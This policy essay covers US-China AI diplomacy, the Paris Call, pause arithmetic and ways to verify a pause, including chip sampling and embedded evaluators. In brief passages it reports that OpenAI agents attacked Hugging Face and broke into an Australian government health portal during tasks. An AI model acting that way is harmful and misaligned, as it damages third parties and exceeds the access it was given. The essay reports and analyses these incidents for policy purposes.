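American export controls on chips create a more basic conflict, because their purpose is to keep China behind. If both countries stopped developing AI today, China would be agreeing to stay second while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips. If the United States lifted the restrictions in return for a pause, it would give up an advantage, and China might use the chips as soon as the pause ended. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including those on chips that Chinese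 companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where they discussed the dangers of AI.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had already reached one narrow agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began in September 2026, when officials held what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Because trade negotiators are in charge, the talks get senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

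After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange, the White House "by November 2026" and China "in November".

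It is doubtful that the exchange took place as the governments had described. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session between officials, or of any testing methods they shared.

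The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without them. This goes further than the nuclear understanding of 2024. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific. Even a written promise would leave a lot of room for argument, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved only formally.

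Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". But he told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant that each country should make its own rules. China speaks more favourably of international governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China would presumably have more influence in such a body than in the American-led forum that Altman wants, so it supports global rules partly because it would help to write them.

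### What an incident channel could do

An incident channel requires much less of the two governments than a joint pause, and it would address a real danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though no one at OpenAI intended it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington might stop them from retaliating, if they believed it.

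Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely reason for sending an alert. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. California law requires such reports, but no federal law does. A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the White House could not have warned anyone sooner unless it had found out another way.

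The two sides have not yet publicly agreed on how serious an incident must be to be reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, expects them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would spare both governments from revealing embarrassing but harmless failures, but it would also exclude most near misses, which are often the best source of lessons. With a lower threshold, each government would learn a lot about the other country's unreleased models, and labs might be slower to tell their own officials about problems.

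Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, EconoTimes reports. A channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still thinks talking could build some confidence, and a few accurate warnings about accidents would give each side a reason to trust the other on something larger.

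### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese industry body. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, and protect their data and computing infrastructure. They also promised to be more open about what their models can do and to support research on the safety of the most advanced systems.

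Most of this would look familiar to an American lab that had signed the White House commitments a year earlier. This matters for a future agreement because the American and Chinese industries at least describe good practice in similar terms. But the Chinese text, unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, doesn't commit companies to naming a level of risk at which they would stop. Signing it also doesn't seem to have changed the companies' public conduct much, since outside graders still gave DeepSeek and Alibaba very poor marks for safety in July 2026.

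A later Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, does contain limits. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published it in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. That result is out of date because models have improved a great deal since then, but the method resembles what Google DeepMind and OpenAI do. A Chinese and an American evaluator could probably compare their thresholds without first having to agree on the main dangers.

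The government has also published advisory guidance. Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, treats loss of human control as a risk and discusses the dangers of open-weight models. China's rules on public AI services are binding. Since 2023, developers have had to register many chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Officials use the assessment largely to control political content, but it already allows Beijing to hold back a release. In June, Washington could do so only by improvising with export controls. If the two governments agreed on a pause, China might be able to impose it on its companies more easily than the United States could, but Americans might have more trouble checking that it had.

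### The Paris call

Macron hosted a wider attempt on 9 November, when governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Press counts of the signatories vary because more countries attended the meeting than signed the text, while fewer companies attended than signed. Global News, for example, lists Japan among the governments that endorsed it, and Libnanews (2026) mentions seven companies. The Canadian prime minister's office published the official list that day. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), it contains these names:

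| Governments | Companies | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that China, Google and Meta are also missing. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part but did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, which may help explain her decision.

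China's absence is a little surprising, because it signed the declaration of an earlier Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign that declaration, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain thought it too vague about global governance and national security, while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. The November text focuses much more on security, and the United States still didn't sign it, so the administration's objection evidently isn't only to the wording of the Paris declaration.

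In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks that builds on existing frameworks and uses common technical standards. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), evaluators will check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and look for signs that people could lose control of a model. The article adds that the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have a way of shutting them down.

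Governments promised secure channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of reprisal. They also agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. The liability promise could be the most useful if they keep it. If an American lab's AI agent attacked a hospital in Norway today, the hospital would have to work out which country's law applied and whom to sue.

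Critics focus on the lack of consequences for a signatory that does nothing. Libnanews notes that the official announcement includes no timetable or sanctions, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

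The list of governments is another weakness, because none of the six has authority over OpenAI or Anthropic at home, though the European members can act through EU law. The Netherlands has unusual influence because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If the signatories wanted to pressure developers that stayed outside an agreement, Dutch export licences would be a stronger tool than anything in the call. The call is open to new signatories, so Google or Japan could still join.

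### A pause and a four-month lag

Suppose the leading American labs agree to stop for six months, while competitors who trail them by four months keep working at their usual pace. The competitors catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends.

More generally, let L be the competitors' lag in months, P the length of the pause, and g their speed during it as a share of their normal speed. The leaders' advantage at the end is

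L − g × P,

measured in months of progress at the normal pace. A negative result means that the competitors have taken the lead.

The lag is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Both estimates are about a year old, but Mozilla's more recent figure for open-weight models, just over four months, is at the low end of both ranges.

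All such figures compare public models and exclude whatever the American labs have built but not released, so the true gap may be larger. They also rely on standard tests. If a trailing lab has trained its model with those tests in mind, the model can do better on them than on unfamiliar work.

| Lag before the pause | Length of the pause | Lead afterwards if followers keep their pace | Lead afterwards if they slow to half |
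|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 weeks | 2.5 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | −2 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 12 months | −8 months | −2 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | −5 months | 1 month |

The last column matters because followers may depend on copying the leaders. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Followers also learn from published research, from engineers who change jobs, and from seeing that something is possible. If they rely heavily on copying, they will slow down as they approach the frontier and run out of new things to copy. In the extreme case, they would catch up with the leaders and stop there, however long the pause lasted.

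But counting on that would be risky. DeepSeek attracted so much attention in January 2025 partly because it published its own training methods, which American researchers studied closely. Companies that have mostly imitated others because it was cheaper might also do more original research once they had nobody to imitate. A shortage of chips could hold Chinese labs back more reliably than a shortage of ideas. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, though he said this while defending his government's export controls.

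The effect of a pause also depends on whether the leaders stop releasing models or stop training them. If they keep training new models but don't release them, followers can't distil those models, and the leaders' real advantage may grow. The danger is that the labs would still be using the models internally. If the leaders stop training but keep selling their existing models, followers can go on copying those until they catch up. A pause that lowered the danger inside the labs would therefore reduce the leaders' advantage more than a pause on releases would.

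Losing a two-month lead might not be a disaster, because the leaders would still have more chips and perhaps better safety methods, and could overtake their competitors again. But a government that believes a small lead could decide a war, or that AI will soon speed up its own development, would want the competitors to pause too, and would want proof that they had.

### What outsiders can see

Verification is easiest for rules about things that are hard to hide. Anyone can tell whether a company has released a model to the public. Large training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a small city, so a new site for them will usually show up in satellite images, planning documents or demand on the power grid. Other rules concern what happens on a computer or in an office, and outsiders may see nothing at all:

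| Rule | What outsiders can observe | What they would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| No release before an agreed date | The release | Very little |
| No training run above an agreed size | Data centres, power use, chip sales | Records of what the chips were doing |
| Safety tests before release | Published results | Access to the model that the company releases |
| A waiting period before internal use | Almost nothing | Access logs and interviews with staff |
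| A ban on certain training methods | Almost nothing | Code, data and training records |

Even a rule about the size of training runs can be only partly checked from outside. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three kinds of method: those a country can use without permission, such as satellite images; inspections that need the other country's consent; and methods that depend on rules about the chips themselves.

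Yonadav Shavit developed the most detailed early plan of the last kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run so it could later show inspectors how it had produced the model in the snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

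Random sampling makes inspecting chips more practical than it sounds. Suppose a company secretly uses 2 percent of its chips for a forbidden run. The chance that a randomly picked chip was not used for the run is 0.98, so the chance that none of n chips were used for it is about 0.98 to the power n. For 150 chips this is about 5 percent, so inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the company. If the company used only 1 percent of its chips, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. These numbers are almost the same whether the company has fifty thousand chips or a million.

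The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about every chip. If the company runs the forbidden project on unlisted chips, sampling the listed ones will never reveal it. A complete list would have been easier to make a few years ago, when TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made most of the world's advanced AI chips. Chinese companies are trying to build a domestic supply, so they have ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still lets them buy. The US government is also investigating possible chip smuggling, according to Mint. Export controls make verification harder in the long run because they push China towards chips that foreigners cannot count.

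Governments may also distrust monitoring features designed by another country's companies. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door for tracking it or switching it off. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. A chip designed to monitor compliance with a treaty would raise much the same fear, even if the treaty was fair.

Countries could monitor AI chips with equipment placed outside the chip, where both sides can inspect it. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. No single approach needs to be perfect, because a cheat would have to defeat all six at once. But they also warn that much of the technology does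 not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to break it. Two governments that wanted to verify a pause in AI development soon would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and informants.

Developers keep finding training methods that get the same ability from less computing, so a limit on the size of training runs will allow more dangerous models each year unless negotiators lower it. Labs can also improve a model considerably after the main training run, with far fewer chips. An agreement that monitored only the biggest data centres would miss some of this work and nearly all of labs' internal use of their models, including tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

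### Inspectors inside the labs

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could see much of what satellites miss. An evaluator working in the building can ask why a monitoring system is switched off, or notice that researchers are already using a model that is supposed to be in a waiting period.

Both companies have since accepted outside evaluation under the Paris call and external auditors under the White House Accord. An auditor who visits for a few weeks is useful, but staff can prepare for the visit. They would find it much harder to hide their usual practices from a colleague who is there all year. Outsiders still know little about how embedded evaluators will work, including who can dismiss them and what they may tell the public. An evaluator who may report only to management could help a well-meaning lab but would not reassure its rivals.

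Each lab would want evaluators to have full access to its rivals but as little as possible to itself. Strict confidentiality agreements and a long ban on evaluators working for competitors would help protect a lab's training methods, but they would also make the job less attractive to the few people who can do it. To limit the information that leaves a lab, evaluators could also run an agreed test on the lab's own computers and report only whether the model passed. Similarly, arms-control researchers have designed devices that confirm the presence of a nuclear warhead without revealing how it works.

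The Chemical Weapons Convention has already had to reconcile international inspection with trade secrets. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants in many countries, including the United States and China. Plants may protect confidential information, for example by covering equipment or switching off screens, as long as they offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions. This system has worked for routine visits. But the US Senate approved joining only on the condition that no samples leave the country for analysis. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected violator, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Countries accept foreign inspectors more readily at ordinary factories than at sites they want to hide.

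Frontier labs look more and more like the second kind of site. In June the US government would not let foreign nationals use Anthropic's best models. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic would need far more access than a customer, and an American evaluator would be no more welcome at DeepSeek. For now, each country would have to rely mainly on its own evaluators and exchange results with the other. The results would be somewhat informative if the evaluators used the same tests and published how they ran them, but a government could tell its evaluators to report whatever suited it.

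Governments could reduce that risk by starting with models that are already public. If American and Chinese institutes separately tested the same open-weight model and got similar results, each would have some reason to trust the other's methods. They could then compare results on closed models before release, which is close to what Bessent said he hoped to discuss. These comparisons would not prove that the evaluators were honest about secret projects. Whistleblowers would be the best protection against a false report, but they would need a safe place to go, and an employee who revealed a secret Chinese or American military project to a foreign government would be committing a serious crime.

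### Access to the American market

A country that cannot inspect a foreign lab can still decide whether to let it sell its models there. The compulsory tests in Hassabis's plan would also cover foreign developers that wanted to deploy frontier models in the United States. This wouldn't need a treaty or Beijing's agreement. The European Union's AI Act already applies to companies that offer their models in Europe, wherever they train them, and American labs have adapted to it because they want European customers.

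The threat of exclusion from the American market puts more pressure on a foreign lab the more business it would lose. Exclusion would seriously hurt Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. A Chinese lab that earns most of its money at home could do without American customers, particularly if it already expected the US government to ban its products for other reasons. China has even less leverage of this kind over the main American labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there.

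A threat to withhold access also has to come with a believable offer to grant it. If a Chinese company took the tests and the US government still excluded it on national security grounds, other companies would conclude that they gained nothing from safety work. Similarly, Washington could offer to relax its export controls on chips in return for verified restraint, but Bessent has presented the controls as a way to stay ahead of China, which leaves little to bargain with. The June order showed that using access to apply pressure also causes problems with allies. Macron warned that American companies could lose value if the government might cut off their customers at any moment.

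Open-weight models are the hardest case. A Chinese developer could publish a model at home as soon as it was ready, and Americans could download it before the review had begun. American law could still forbid cloud providers to host an unapproved model, require Hugging Face to remove it, and make businesses liable for using it. Most companies would probably obey, so the developer would lose paying customers and some of its influence, but a determined individual would still find a copy.

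Someone outside the United States can use an open-weight model to attack an American hospital. Keeping the model off the American market protects American customers from a product that might fail them, but does very little against misuse from abroad. To prevent that misuse, the developer's own government would have to stop the developer from publishing the weights. Beijing has some reason to do this with Chinese developers, since criminals could use the same models against Chinese hospitals. This shared danger gives the American and Chinese governments something to negotiate about even while they compete.
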